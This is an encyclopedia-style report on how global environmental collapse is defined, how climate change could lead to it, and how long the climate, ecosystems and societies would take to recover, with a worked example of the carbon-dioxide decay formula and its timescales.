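# Environmental collapse and recovery: how long societies and the climate would take to stabilise

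## What do collapse, recovery and stabilisation mean?

Environmental collapse, in the broad sense, is the breakdown of human societies after damage to the climate, soils, water or living things on which they depend. Archaeologists have long studied past breakdowns. Climate scientists and philosophers now also ask whether today's global society could break down, and how long the survivors would take to rebuild. Human extinction would leave nobody alive, whereas the end of present-day civilisation (the linked global society of industrial farming, large energy use, long-distance trade and states) could leave millions or even billions of survivors. Philosophers disagree about how much worse extinction would be. Evidence that people would survive a collapse does little to show whether power stations would keep running.

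Estimates of how long recovery would take range from decades to hundreds of thousands of years, in good part because people measure different things and call them all "recovery".

### Definitions of collapse

The archaeologist Joseph Tainter (1988) wrote in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* that a society has collapsed when it displays "a rapid, significant loss of an established ...". This definition is still a common starting point, and *Theories and Models* (Roman, 2023) opens its survey of explanations for collapse with it. Complexity here means how many specialised roles, levels of government and connected institutions a society has. Tainter cites counts of at most a few dozen distinct social roles in a hunter-gatherer society, compared with 10,000 to 20,000 occupations in modern European censuses.

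In Tainter's definition, "established" means that the society had maintained its level of complexity, or had been building towards it, for more than one or two generations. Tainter therefore treats the end of Charlemagne's empire as a failed attempt at empire-building rather than a collapse. "Rapid" means within a few decades at most, and a slower or milder loss counts only as "weakness and decline". Some of Tainter's own cases took longer than that. By the book's dates, the Maya cities of the southern lowlands fell one by one between the middle of the eighth century and about 900, and the Mycenaean civilisation of Greece disappeared between about 1200 and 1050 BC. A single palace or city can collapse quickly even when the surrounding region takes a century or more.

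The philosopher William MacAskill defines collapse differently in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He says civilisation has collapsed if society has lost the ability to create most industrial and post-industrial technology. A world of large farming kingdoms with courts, tax collectors and scribes would count as collapsed under this definition, even if archaeologists considered it complex.

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Luisa Rodriguez defines collapse by the failure of the systems that keep people alive, because the aim is to find out whether a collapse would kill everyone. These critical systems are industrial agriculture, water transport and purification, power, transport, telecommunications and effective government. A system has collapsed when it produces little or none of its usual output, and civilisation has collapsed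 when nearly all of these systems are down worldwide at the same time for more than six months. Rodriguez doesn't include traditional farming, so civilisation could count as collapsed while a billion smallholders went on growing their own food.

The definitions disagree about the fall of the western Roman Empire, whose last emperor lost his throne in 476. Tainter calls Rome the prime example of collapse, but its fall doesn't meet MacAskill's definition, because the Romans had no industrial technology to lose, or Rodriguez's, because most of the world was untouched. If power, water and government failed everywhere for eight months and engineers then restored them, Rodriguez would count that as a collapse. MacAskill probably would not, provided that the factories and the know-how had survived.

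Rome, the Maya and Mycenae collapsed in Tainter's sense, each in one region while societies elsewhere kept functioning. Nobody has observed a collapse of the kind Rodriguez describes. Past cases are still relevant to it, but they are limited evidence because every recorded recovery took place in a world that had not collapsed as a whole.

Another criticism of Tainter's definition is that it leaves out what makes collapse bad. In *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo point out that if collapse means a loss of hierarchy, it includes the break-up of the colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century, which most people would celebrate. Tainter also included this case among his collapses, with the reservation that the home governments of Britain, France and Spain carried on. Steel and colleagues propose instead that a society collapses when it loses the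 collective capacity to meet most of its people's basic needs, which include at least water, food and security, and the loss is hard to reverse.

Steel and colleagues' proposal fits the moral worry better, but it is harder to apply to the distant past. Archaeologists can find an abandoned town much more easily than they can find out why its people left. Scholars of the Maya agree that the divine kings lost their power, but dispute what happened to everyone else. Steel and colleagues would call it a collapse if people died of hunger, disease and war, but adaptation if they mostly moved away in search of something better. Tainter left this question open when he summarised the evidence, attributing the lost population to either higher mortality or emigration.

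A society can lose a large share of its people without collapsing. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans and around a tenth of the world's population, according to A Happier World, a group whose video on collapse draws on MacAskill's book. Yet it did little harm to technology, and European states and towns carried on through it.

In this report, collapse means a large, fairly rapid and lasting loss of a society's political, economic and technical organisation, often with a fall in population. The definition is fairly broad because the subject runs from Bronze Age palaces to a possible worldwide breakdown. Global collapse has a narrower meaning, close to Rodriguez's. It is the failure of industrial food, water, power and government across nearly the whole world at once.

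### What the survivors would have left

In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) sort the possible outcomes of a global collapse by whether farming and industry survive. The most severe outcome is extinction. In the next, people survive without farming or industry and live by hunting and gathering. This is commonly called stone-age reversion, although the survivors would be living among scrap steel and the remains of libraries. In the third, people farm but have no industry, like nearly everyone before the industrial revolution. In the least severe, survivors or their descendants have industry again.

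The states are in this order because industry needs a food surplus to feed people who do not farm. A catastrophe that destroys farming will therefore probably destroy industry too, while one that destroys industry may leave farming in place. Of these states, only extinction is final. A population of farmers that survives the first years could stay as it is for a very long time, industrialise, or die out in a second disaster. Even a long period without industry would not show that industry will never return.

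An existential catastrophe is usually defined as human extinction or some other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The philosopher Toby Ord's scheme includes collapse without recovery in this category, as the EA Forum's entry on *Civilizational collapse* notes. A collapse followed by recovery is not an existential catastrophe, however terrible it is.

Baum and colleagues wrote mainly about fast catastrophes, such as nuclear war or a pandemic, and they caution that only some of their discussion may apply to slow ones such as global warming. A slow catastrophe gives people more time to adapt, but the new conditions may also last longer. Rodriguez expects the cold and dark after a nuclear war to pass within about a decade, after which survivors could return to ordinary farming, but survivors of a collapse caused by climate change would have to rebuild in the climate that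 helped cause it.

### What recovers, from what state and to what level

Writers on this subject often discuss recovery but seldom define it. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, an essay on catastrophes short of extinction, says the word has no standard definition and proposes that a civilisation has recovered when it regains technology up to, but not beyond, the level at which it could cause its own collapse. This definition is specific, but it is only one of many possible targets, and a society could reach it with a fraction of its former population.

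The time a society takes to recover can differ by centuries depending on the measure used. Rome had about a million inhabitants in the first two centuries AD and did not pass that figure again until the 1930s, according to the *End Notes* to *What We Owe The Future*. Italians had overtaken the ancients in technology long before then, and by the 1930s they had railways, electric light and aircraft. The western empire has never recovered its political unity, because no single state has ruled all of its territory since. In China, the Western Chou kingdom fell in 771 BC, on Tainter's dates, and effective unity did not return until 221 BC. Yet those five and a half centuries of war between rival states also produced Confucius and much of classical Chinese philosophy, along with many technical advances.

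Even within one city, some things recover much sooner than others. Days after the atomic bomb fell on Hiroshima, a few people were withdrawing money from the Bank of Japan there. Fire had destroyed most of the account records, so the bank took its customers at their word. The notes to *What We Owe The Future* describe this as astonishing resilience, but add that large parts of the city still lay in ruins months or even years after the war, and that the bomb's effects on health outlasted the rebuilding. One could defend saying that Hiroshima recovered within days or that it took decades, depending on what one measured.

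An estimate such as "three hundred years to recover" can be assessed only if it specifies a starting state, a measure and a target. For example, it could mean three hundred years to get from farming without industry to the energy use of 1900. The target needs as much scrutiny as the measure. A world population of one billion would be a full recovery if the target were the population of about 1800, but it would fall far short if the target were today's population.

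A disturbed system has stabilised when it stops changing quickly, whether or not it has returned to its earlier state. A climate that settles three degrees warmer than before has stabilised but not recovered. The same is true of a society that survives by farming for a thousand years without rebuilding any power stations.

Four things in particular recover at different speeds after an environmental collapse: the climate, ecosystems, human population, and complexity together with industry.

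The climate is usually compared with that of the Holocene, the warm period that began more than 10,000 years ago. Ice cores suggest that the Holocene climate has been unusually stable, and farming and the states that grew out of it arose during this period. Baum and colleagues think this may not be a coincidence, since humans had much the same mental abilities for some 250,000 years or more before then. A return to Holocene conditions is therefore a natural target for climate recovery, but a distant one. In the models that Baum and colleagues cite, greenhouse gas emissions prolong the present warm period by anything from 30,000 to 500,000 years.

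Some changes could also continue after their cause has stopped. A tipping point is a threshold past which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself. If warming pushed the Greenland ice sheet past such a point, the ice would keep shrinking even if temperatures rose no further. The sea can thus keep rising after the air has stopped warming, so "the climate has stabilised" may be true of air temperature but not of sea level.

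Ecosystem recovery depends partly on the climate but also has delays of its own. Modern agriculture has left some farmland salty or stripped of topsoil. Baum and colleagues expect this land to improve gradually after a collapse, which would make farming easier for later generations than for the first. Extinct species do not return, so an ecosystem may regain its tree cover or fertility without regaining all its former species.

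Population can change much faster than either. A small group of survivors on a continent would have plenty of land to spread into, and its numbers could grow a great deal without industry. But in Baum and colleagues' account, reaching the present world population depends on whether farming and industry return.

The time needed to redevelop industry is the hardest of the four to estimate. Industry arose independently only once, in Britain, and spread from there. The Chinese, Greeks, Indians and Romans all had advanced farming civilisations with large trading networks, but none of them industrialised on their own. The few thousand years between the first farms and the first factories may be typical or unusually short, and Baum and colleagues decline to say which because there is only one case.

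## Which environmental changes could cause a global collapse?

Most research on this question concerns climate change. Species loss, overuse of fresh water and ocean acidification could also contribute. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, points out that these problems reinforce one another but have had less attention. Researchers have traced in most detail how food shortages could lead to collapse. Warming ruins harvests, food becomes scarce and expensive, and hungry countries fall into conflict or lose their governments.

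### How much warming to expect

By 2024 the world was about 1.3°C warmer than before industrialisation. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects that under current policies warming would reach about 2.7°C by 2100 (with a range of about 2.2 to 3.4°C) and then continue. If governments met all their 2030 and 2035 targets, the central estimate would fall only to 2.6°C. If they also kept every announced long-term promise, it would be 1.9°C. The UN Environment Programme estimates 2.8°C under current policies, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). The agency now considers it inevitable that warming will pass 1.5°C, the limit governments aimed for in the Paris Agreement. Even its most favourable pathway peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

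Part of the uncertainty comes from climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, estimates that it is likely between 2.5 and 4°C and very likely between 2 and 5°C. The same emissions could therefore produce considerably more warming than the central estimate.

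Richards, Gauch and Allwood (2023) mention that quickly burning all available fossil fuels would cause about 12°C of warming. That worst case looks remote. Kemp accepts that cheap renewable energy has made even the highest of the IPCC's standard emissions scenarios increasingly unlikely, though he warns that natural feedbacks could still raise temperatures. Many of the most alarming estimates of harm are for warming of 4°C or more, which is above Climate Action Tracker's whole range for 2100.

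### From failed harvests to failed states

Richards, Lupton and Allwood (2021), in *Re-framing the threat of global warming*, looked for modern evidence on each step by which environmental change could disrupt food supplies and lead to collapse. They went through about 3,000 publications and kept 41 that used data from 1990 onwards. No modern society has collapsed as ancient ones did, so they searched for three outcomes that accompanied past collapses: starvation (9 studies), deaths in conflict (20) and emigration (12). They drew a diagram of the causes and effects in each study, then merged the 41 diagrams into one with 39 variables and 105 links.

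In the first step of the chain, physical changes reduce harvests. Drought, floods and crop disease destroy crops directly, and a river that runs dry leaves farmers without irrigation. A country that loses its harvest can usually import food, so the greater danger is that several large producers fail in the same year. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that, in the four main maize-producing regions, the chance of production losses above 10% in any given year is 7% at 2°C of warming and 86% at 4°C. This step is the best quantified in the chain, but the estimate covers only maize. A loss of that size would cause a price shock but would not by itself starve the world, since people could eat some of the grain now fed to livestock.

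When food prices rise, a government can protect its own people by banning exports, which leaves less food for every country that depends on imports. Other exporters then have a reason to do the same. Richards and colleagues note that global markets make countries safer against a local crop failure but more exposed to a sudden halt in trade. How far export bans would spread in a very bad year is guesswork.

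Researchers know fairly exactly how much food a person needs to survive, but they have no comparable threshold for how scarce food must become before people fight or leave. They have studied conflict more than starvation or migration, mostly with statistical methods. Kemp summarises the wider research as showing that climate change can worsen or trigger conflict under conditions such as weak government and ethnic division. Nobody knows whether this relationship would hold at temperatures outside modern experience.

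The evidence for state failure is thinner. Richards and colleagues searched for studies of starvation, conflict and emigration because these are easier to count, and left institutional breakdown to later work. Their diagram shows food insecurity leading to economic shocks and political instability, which in turn raise the risk of collapse. But they found no studies that linked starvation, conflict deaths or emigration to collapse itself.

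The idea that several failed states could lead to a global collapse is conjecture. Refugees could strain the countries that receive them, and a war could cut off food to neighbouring countries, but these effects are much less severe than power, water and government failing on every continent. Most of the regional and national studies cover Africa, the Middle East and Asia, and about half of all 41 studies cover less than a decade. No large industrial country in modern times has lost its essential systems because harvests failed elsewhere.

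It is also easy to read too much into the diagram. A thick line between two variables means that many studies examined the link, not that the effect is large. Where studies disagreed about a relationship, Richards and colleagues drew the version with the most support, so the diagram leaves out some of the disagreement. It is a good map of what could lead to what, but it doesn't show how likely any of it is.

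### Climate Endgame and the Hothouse Earth

*Climate Endgame* is an agenda for research into the worst outcomes of climate change. Kemp and colleagues define global catastrophic risk as the probability of losing 25% of the world's population, along with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within years or decades. They call a loss of 10% "global decimation". With today's population, these losses would mean roughly two billion and 800 million deaths. Kemp and colleagues do not predict either loss, and they describe the thresholds as partly arbitrary.

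About 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. In one projection, that number could reach around two billion by about 2070, with many of them in states that are already fragile. The projection assumes fairly high emissions and population growth, with about 2.8°C of warming by 2070. That is more warming than Climate Action Tracker's central estimate for 2100 under current policies. The fragility ratings come from a 2021 index, and some of those states may be much stronger or weaker by 2070.

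Kemp and colleagues argue that scientists have neglected such outcomes. A text-mining study that Kemp cites found that fewer than 10% of the mentions of temperature rise in IPCC reports refer to 3°C or more. Yet over 60% of the IPCC authors who answered a *Nature* survey expected at least that much warming this century. *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie, 2022) agrees that researchers should study catastrophe but argues that the IPCC and public debate already give it too much weight. Its example is RCP8.5, a very high emissions scenario that Kemp now considers increasingly unlikely. *Reply to Burgess et al* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) answers that the risks are "neglected, plausible, and safe to study". Both sides could be right about the IPCC, since one counts mentions of temperatures and the other counts uses of a scenario,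 and scientists can use RCP8.5 without studying what would happen to governments.

In 2018, Will Steffen and colleagues proposed that warming could set off one tipping point after another until the planet heated itself, an idea known as Hothouse Earth. *The risk of a hothouse Earth trajectory*, a 2026 paper by Ripple, Wolf and colleagues, updates the argument and distinguishes a hothouse trajectory from a hothouse state. On a hothouse trajectory, feedbacks commit the planet to much higher temperatures even if people later cut emissions, and this trajectory is far easier to avoid than to reverse. A hothouse state is the extremely hot world that might follow centuries or more later.

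Ripple and colleagues count sixteen large parts of the climate system that could tip, ten of which would add to global warming if they did. In one of their examples, melting Arctic ice exposes darker surfaces, which absorb more sunlight. Meltwater from Greenland weakens the Atlantic currents that carry heat north, tropical rain belts shift, and parts of the Amazon dry out. The dying forest releases carbon, which warms the planet further and melts more ice. In model results they report, temporarily passing a temperature limit raises the risk of tipping by up to 72% compared with staying below it. This is a relative increase, so a risk of 10% would become about 17%.

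Nobody can say how likely such a cascade is. The threshold for losing the Greenland ice sheet, for instance, could lie anywhere between 0.8 and 3.4°C of warming. Ripple and colleagues acknowledge that there is no precise scientific answer to whether the world is now at risk of entering the trajectory. Some feedbacks also limit warming, above all that a hotter planet radiates more heat into space. In the projections Ripple and colleagues cite, warming by 2300 reaches about 3.3°C under a middle-of-the-road emissions scenario and 9.6°C under the highest one. Human emissions therefore still have a very large effect on long-term warming, at least in these models, which may leave out some of the feedbacks.

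The rate of warming has risen from about 0.05°C per decade in the mid-twentieth century to about 0.31°C today. The 2026 State of the Climate report, an annual check on the planet's "vital signs", said that Earth's systems had moved "deeper into uncharted territory", as reported in CBS News' *Climate change pushed Earth to its limits in 2026* (2026). These records are evidence of environmental change, but they are little guide to how well governments and food markets would cope with it.

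### Derailment: damage that prevents repair

Projections for 2100 depend on assumptions about future policy. James Dyke, an Earth system scientist at the University of Exeter, argues that worsening disasters could slow governments' efforts to cut emissions, although people often expect them to speed those efforts up. In a 2026 paper in *Environmental Research Letters*, Dyke and colleagues call this danger derailment risk, meaning that the consequences of climate change make it harder to deal with the causes.

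*The worse climate change gets, the harder it becomes to stop it* (Dyke, 2026) describes two loops that run at the same time. In one, people respond to losses from storms and droughts by cutting emissions, which limits later losses. In the other, the same losses use up the money and political attention needed to cut emissions. If the second loop is stronger, warming speeds up while the society that has to respond gets weaker.

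Debt is the clearest example. After a storm wrecks a poor country's roads and farms, lenders consider the country a riskier borrower and charge its government more interest. As interest takes up more of its revenue, the government drops plans for flood defences and clean energy, so the next storm does more damage. Dyke also mentions conflict, which undermines the international cooperation needed to cut emissions, and the political response to the deadly 2024 floods in the Spanish city of Valencia. Support grew afterwards for Vox, a far-right party that denies climate change and blamed left-wing environmental policies for leaving people exposed.

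These examples support the two halves of the argument unevenly. The debt loop is plausible, but it is worst in the countries most exposed to climate change, and by Kemp's figures ten countries account for more than three-quarters of all emissions to date. The loop would damage poor countries' ability to adapt much more than it would affect global temperature. Derailment has to happen in the large emitters to add much warming. The rise of Vox is more relevant to the argument, though a party can gain votes for many reasons and a single election trend can't separate them.

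Recent evidence is mixed. Climate Action Tracker reports that the United States, Canada and New Zealand are rolling back climate policy, and that overall progress has stalled for five years. Yet clean sources met all the growth in world electricity demand in 2025, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil route, strengthened the case for renewables by exposing the cost of relying on imported fuel. Even a distracted government may build clean power where it is the cheapest option.

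Derailment still matters for the question of collapse because it weakens the common, reassuring assumption that the world has ruled out warming above 3°C. Dyke disputed that assumption in an earlier statement from the University of Exeter. A projection of 2.7°C depends on current policies continuing, and climate damage might stop them.

### How a second shock could make it worse

Warming might do the most harm in combination with another disaster. Kemp and colleagues define a latent risk as a danger that stays dormant until conditions change. A rich, connected world could manage a hotter climate, but the same climate could be deadly for the survivors of a nuclear war, who would have no grain imports, air conditioning or new crop varieties.

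The clearest example is stratospheric aerosol injection, a technology meant to limit warming. Aircraft or balloons would spread fine particles high in the atmosphere to reflect some sunlight back into space. This would cool the planet fairly cheaply, but it would not remove the greenhouse gases. The particles fall out within a year or two, whereas much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries, so someone would have to keep replacing the particles for as long as the gases remained. If the injections stopped, the warming they had masked would return. Kemp describes decades' worth of warming happening within years, an effect known as termination shock.

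The severity would depend on how much warming the particles had been offsetting. Ending a programme that offset a few tenths of a degree would cause a modest rebound, but if it had offset 2°C, farmers would face a much faster change in climate than any in recorded history. A milder version of this rebound may already be under way, because air pollution also reflects sunlight and countries are cleaning it up. Ripple and colleagues estimate that losing this cooling effect could add up to about 0.5°C of warming.

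A short interruption would not necessarily be disastrous, because any country with the aircraft and the particles could restart the injections and would have strong reasons to do so quickly. Termination is dangerous mainly if something disables all of those countries at once for years. Injection could therefore improve the typical outcome but make the worst outcome more severe.

Kemp illustrates this with an imagined future. By 2075 the world has warmed by 4°C, and after a hurricane strikes New York, NATO begins injecting aerosols. Growing international tension leads to nuclear war, and the nuclear winter that follows disables the injection system. A few billion people survive the cold but then face 4.5°C of warming within decades. New diseases spread, the survivors fail to rebuild the technology they need, and humanity dies out.

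The story is deliberately speculative, and each extra event makes that exact sequence less likely. Many other sequences could also end badly, and the total risk is the sum of them all, so the low probability of this one is a weak criticism. A stronger criticism is that nuclear war causes most of the deaths in the story. Warming makes the war somewhat more likely and its aftermath much harsher, but neither Kemp nor anyone else has measured by how much.

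### How likely is a climate-caused collapse?

Toby Ord and William MacAskill have both given influential assessments that rate the risk from climate change as low. Ord put the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 1,000. MacAskill thought it hard to see how warming could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation.

Kemp objects that both answer an easier question than the one they pose. Ord roughly estimates the direct effects of heat and concludes that some of the Earth would stay habitable. MacAskill asks whether large-scale farming would still be possible and concludes that it would. Societies can fall apart on habitable, fertile land, and Kemp argues that climate has contributed to many past collapses without making farming impossible. He also considers Ord's precise figure largely baseless, given that even the best forecasters of world politics have little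 accuracy more than a year ahead. (Kemp has a separate complaint about the term "existential risk" itself.)

Kemp finds Mark Lynas's *Our Final Warning* the most compelling popular account. Lynas concludes that warming of 4°C could threaten a global collapse and that 5 to 6°C or more could end in human extinction. He relies partly on an analogy with mass extinctions in the distant past, which is weaker than Kemp allows. A mass extinction removes a large share of species, but humans already live in almost every climate and can store food, move and change their crops.

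Ord has good reason to ask whether people could still live and farm somewhere, because his estimate of 1 in 1,000 covers only extinction and other permanent losses. It excludes a collapse that killed billions and took five hundred years to repair. The chance of a global collapse could therefore be much higher, and the estimate is not evidence that present-day civilisation is safe.

MacAskill's claim is about collapse itself, so this defence doesn't help him. His best defence rests on the word "directly". If warming could bring down civilisation only through a world war, its contribution to the risk is the extra chance of war it causes, plus the extra harm it does afterwards. That contribution might be small. The food system of 2075 will probably also have better crops and richer customers than today's, which would help it absorb bad harvests. Kemp could reply that small additions to many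 dangers may add up to a large one, and that the world has not always become more cooperative as it has grown richer.

Kemp is right that neither philosopher's argument, as he describes it, settles how large the indirect risks are. But the weakness of their estimates doesn't show that the true risk is higher, and Kemp gives no estimate of his own. He writes that we simply do not know whether ecological disruption could spiral into extinction. At the 2.7°C of warming that current policies imply, the evidence on harvests and conflict makes regional famines and failed states a serious prospect. The case for a global collapse depends much more on warming of 4°C or above, or on a war or other disaster striking a world already weakened by warming.

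## How long would the climate and ecosystems take to settle?

How long the climate takes to settle depends mostly on what disturbed it. Soot from burning cities or dust from a volcano cools the world for a year to a decade or so, until it falls out of the air. Most carbon dioxide leaves the air within a few centuries, but some stays and keeps the world warmer for hundreds of thousands of years.

### Soot and volcanic dust

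An eruption cools the whole planet only if it throws material above the clouds, because rain washes out anything lower within weeks. Most of the cooling comes from sulphur gas, which turns into bright droplets that reflect sunlight. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in June 1991 and cooled the world by about half a degree over the following year. Most of the effect had gone within three years. The much larger eruption of Tambora in 1815 caused the "year without a summer" in Europe and New England in 1816.

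Soot does more harm because it absorbs sunlight, which darkens the ground and heats the surrounding air. The heated air carries the soot higher, where it lasts longer. Robock, Oman and Stenchikov (2007) simulated a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper air. The world cooled by 7 to 8°C for several years and was still 4°C colder than normal after a decade. When Coupe and colleagues (2019) repeated the simulation with a newer model, the soot cleared faster but the first years were even colder. Rodriguez's figure of about a decade is therefore reasonable for the worst of the cold, though perhaps a little short for a full return to normal. Nobody has observed how much soot burning cities would send that high, so how cold it would get is less certain than roughly how long the cold would last.

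### Where the carbon dioxide goes

Carbon dioxide leaves the air by moving into plants, soils, seawater and eventually rock, rather than by breaking down. Each of these takes it up at a different rate.

Plants and the upper ocean absorb some of the added carbon dioxide within years. Plants grow faster in air rich in carbon dioxide and store some of the carbon in wood and soil, while surface water dissolves more of the gas. In *Carbon dioxide and climate impulse response functions*, Joos, Roth and colleagues (2013) used fifteen models to simulate a sudden release of 100 billion tonnes of carbon, roughly ten years of emissions at today's rate. On average, the land and the ocean had each absorbed nearly 20 billion tonnes after two decades. The land then absorbed little more, and in most models it later released some of its carbon. In a few runs it lost carbon overall, probably because dead plants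 and soil decay faster in a warmer world.

The deep ocean takes centuries to absorb carbon dioxide because surface water mixes downwards slowly. Seawater can hold a lot of the gas because it reacts with dissolved carbonate to form bicarbonate. But the reaction uses up the carbonate, so each further tonne is harder to absorb, and air and water eventually reach a balance with part of the excess still in the air. *Atmospheric Lifetime of Fossil Fuel Carbon Dioxide* (Archer, Eby and colleagues, 2009) compared nine models of this process. After a release of 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, the amount in the air fell about 63% of the way to its new balance in roughly 250 years, and about 20% of the release was still in the air once that balance was reached. For 5,000 billion tonnes, close to all the fossil fuel in the ground, the figures were 450 years and 35%.

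Over the next few thousand years, the shells of dead plankton on the sea floor dissolve in the more acidic water. This restores the carbonate, so the ocean can take up more carbon dioxide. In Archer and colleagues' models, the timescale is 3,000 to 7,000 years. The supply of shells is limited because the dissolving sediment leaves a layer of clay that protects the shells below. A release of 5,000 billion tonnes would use up nearly all the shells within reach, and the weathering of limestone on land would have to restore the rest of the carbonate.

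The last process is the weathering of silicate rocks such as basalt and granite. Rainwater containing carbon dioxide slowly dissolves the rock, rivers carry the products to the sea, and the carbon ends up in new limestone. The reaction speeds up in a warmer and wetter world, so it counteracts warming, but very slowly. Models suggest that it takes about 240,000 years (range 170,000 to 380,000) to reduce the remaining excess carbon dioxide to 37% of its initial size. By one estimate, 10 to 15% of the carbon people release will still be in the air after 10,000 years, and 7% after 100,000.

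### A worked example

Joos and colleagues summarised the average of their models in a formula for the fraction of a release that is still in the air after *t* years:

fraction left = 0.2173 + 0.2240e^(−t/394.4) + 0.2824e^(−t/36.54) + 0.2763e^(−t/4.304)

When *t* is zero, each exponential equals 1 and the four coefficients add up to 1, because all the gas is still in the air. The terms then shrink at different speeds, which roughly reflect the fast and slow parts of the carbon cycle. But Joos and colleagues chose the terms to fit the curve, and none represents a particular process.

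After 100 years, the last term is almost zero, the third has shrunk from 0.2824 to 0.018, and the second has shrunk from 0.2240 to 0.174. Adding the constant, 0.2173, gives a total of about 0.41, so about 41% of the gas remains. After 1,000 years, only the constant and 0.018 from the second term are left, or about 24% of the gas. The models themselves averaged 25%, give or take 9 percentage points.

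The formula also shows that the early rate of decline is a poor guide to the later rate. Half of the gas is gone after about 45 years, but getting down to a quarter takes about 760. If the gas kept halving every 45 years, only a quarter would remain after 90 years and almost nothing after 500.

Joos and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 years only. Much later, sediments and rocks will remove nearly all of the share that the curve treats as permanent. The curve also applies only to a small release into air with the carbon dioxide level of 2010. A larger share of a larger release stays in the air. Compared with a release of 100 billion tonnes, the average share in the air over the first century was about a third higher for 1,000 billion tonnes and about twice as high for 5,000 billion.

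Later emissions also slow the removal of earlier ones, because they fill the same stores. In one model, Joos and colleagues added the 100 billion tonnes while emissions continued at a very high rate, and more than 80% of that addition was still in the air after 1,000 years. A collapse that ended emissions early would leave the ocean able to absorb more of what people had already released.

### Why the warming stops but does not reverse

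After a century, more than half of the gas is gone, but the world has hardly cooled because the ocean is still warming.

Joos and colleagues' numbers illustrate this. If all 100 billion tonnes stayed in the air and the ocean had time to adjust, the surface would warm by 0.49°C (assuming that doubling carbon dioxide causes 3°C of warming). But the ocean warms slowly because of its enormous heat capacity, so after 20 years the surface is only about 0.20°C warmer. By year 100, so much gas has left the air that the remainder could sustain only 0.21°C of warming. The surface is already about that warm, so its temperature has little tendency to rise or fall. By year 1,000, three-quarters of the gas has left the air, but the warming has fallen by less than a third, to 0.14°C.

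The warming persists partly because each extra tonne of carbon dioxide traps less heat than the one before, so removing the first tonnes when concentrations are high makes relatively little difference. In model runs, about 21% of the peak warming lasted into the final, rock-weathering stage, compared with only about 10% of the carbon dioxide.

The zero emissions commitment is the temperature change that follows an end to carbon dioxide emissions. Sanderson, Brovkin and colleagues (2025), in *flat10MIP*, measured it in climate models by simulating emissions of 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year for a century, then stopping them abruptly. Fifty years later, the warming or cooling was on average 30% smaller than in older experiments, in which emissions kept growing until they stopped. Since real emissions have been fairly flat for over a decade, the newer set-up is probably the better guide.

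*Decomposition of the Zero Emissions Commitment* (Sanderson, Sandstad and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects in ten such models. Fifty years after emissions stopped, delayed ocean warming had added about 0.22°C and the uptake of carbon dioxide had removed about 0.23°C. These nearly cancel only because the two processes happen to run at similar speeds, and in individual models they don't match exactly. Eight of the ten models cooled slightly and two kept warming, and the warmest and coolest results differed by about 0.6°C.

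The balance also seems to depend on how hot the world already is. In *Response of ice sheets, sea-ice and sea level in climate stabilisation*, Smith, Bilge and colleagues (2026) stopped emissions in a British model at several levels of warming between 1.5 and 5°C. Temperatures then stayed nearly flat at 2°C or below and rose slowly at higher levels. In *State Dependence of Zero Emissions Commitment (ZEC) in Multi-Model TIPMIP Simulations*, Gibbs, Jones and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern in preliminary results from several models, although the models' results differ more as the world gets hotter. Current policies lead to about 2.7°C by 2100, so survivors of a collapse around then would probably face a little more warming.

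In *Climate Stabilisation Under Net Zero CO2 Emissions*, Borowiak, King and colleagues (2025) estimated that the global temperature becomes stable a median of about 90 years after emissions stop, with individual models ranging from 64 to 330 years. The global average also hides regional changes. In *Detectability of Post‐Net Zero Climate Changes*, King, Alastrué de Asenjo and colleagues (2025) used one model to simulate the 1,000 years after emissions stop, for seven stopping dates between 2030 and 2060. In the simulations, many places in the southern hemisphere kept warming and many in the northern hemisphere cooled, by enough to detect within a few centuries.

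King and colleagues' runs also show that a 30-year delay in stopping emissions still affects temperatures more than 900 years later. By then, the coolest years in the run where emissions stopped in 2060 were hotter than the hottest years in the run where they stopped in 2030. The later stop added about 600 billion tonnes of carbon. These results come from a single model, with high emissions up to the stopping date, but the slow decline found by Joos and colleagues is consistent with them.

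An abrupt end to emissions describes a global collapse better than it describes any climate policy, because power stations and factories would stop almost at once. The experiments leave out some of what would follow. The air pollution that now masks some of the warming would wash out within weeks, so the first years might well be hotter. Methane from gas wells and landfills would then fade, since methane lasts only about 12 years on average in the atmosphere. Survivors who kept cattle or grew rice would still emit some. The temperature would probably jump and then fall back a little before settling.

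### Sea level, ice sheets and the Atlantic circulation

Water expands as it warms, and heat takes centuries to reach the deep ocean, which is part of the reason the sea keeps rising after the air has stopped warming. In Joos and colleagues' models, expansion from the 100-billion-tonne release raised the sea by 1.8 cm after 100 years and 4.6 cm after 1,000, even though the air was cooling slightly by then.

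Melting ice adds much more. The International Cryosphere Climate Initiative's summary, *IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) Release of WG1 Report*, gives the IPCC's projections for the next 2,000 years. The sea would rise by 2 to 3 metres if warming stays at 1.5°C, by 2 to 6 metres at 2°C and by 19 to 22 metres at 5°C. The last figure averages about a metre per century. The sea would still be rising then. Around 125,000 years ago, when the world was 0.5 to 1.5°C warmer than before industrialisation, the sea was 5 to 10 metres higher than today.

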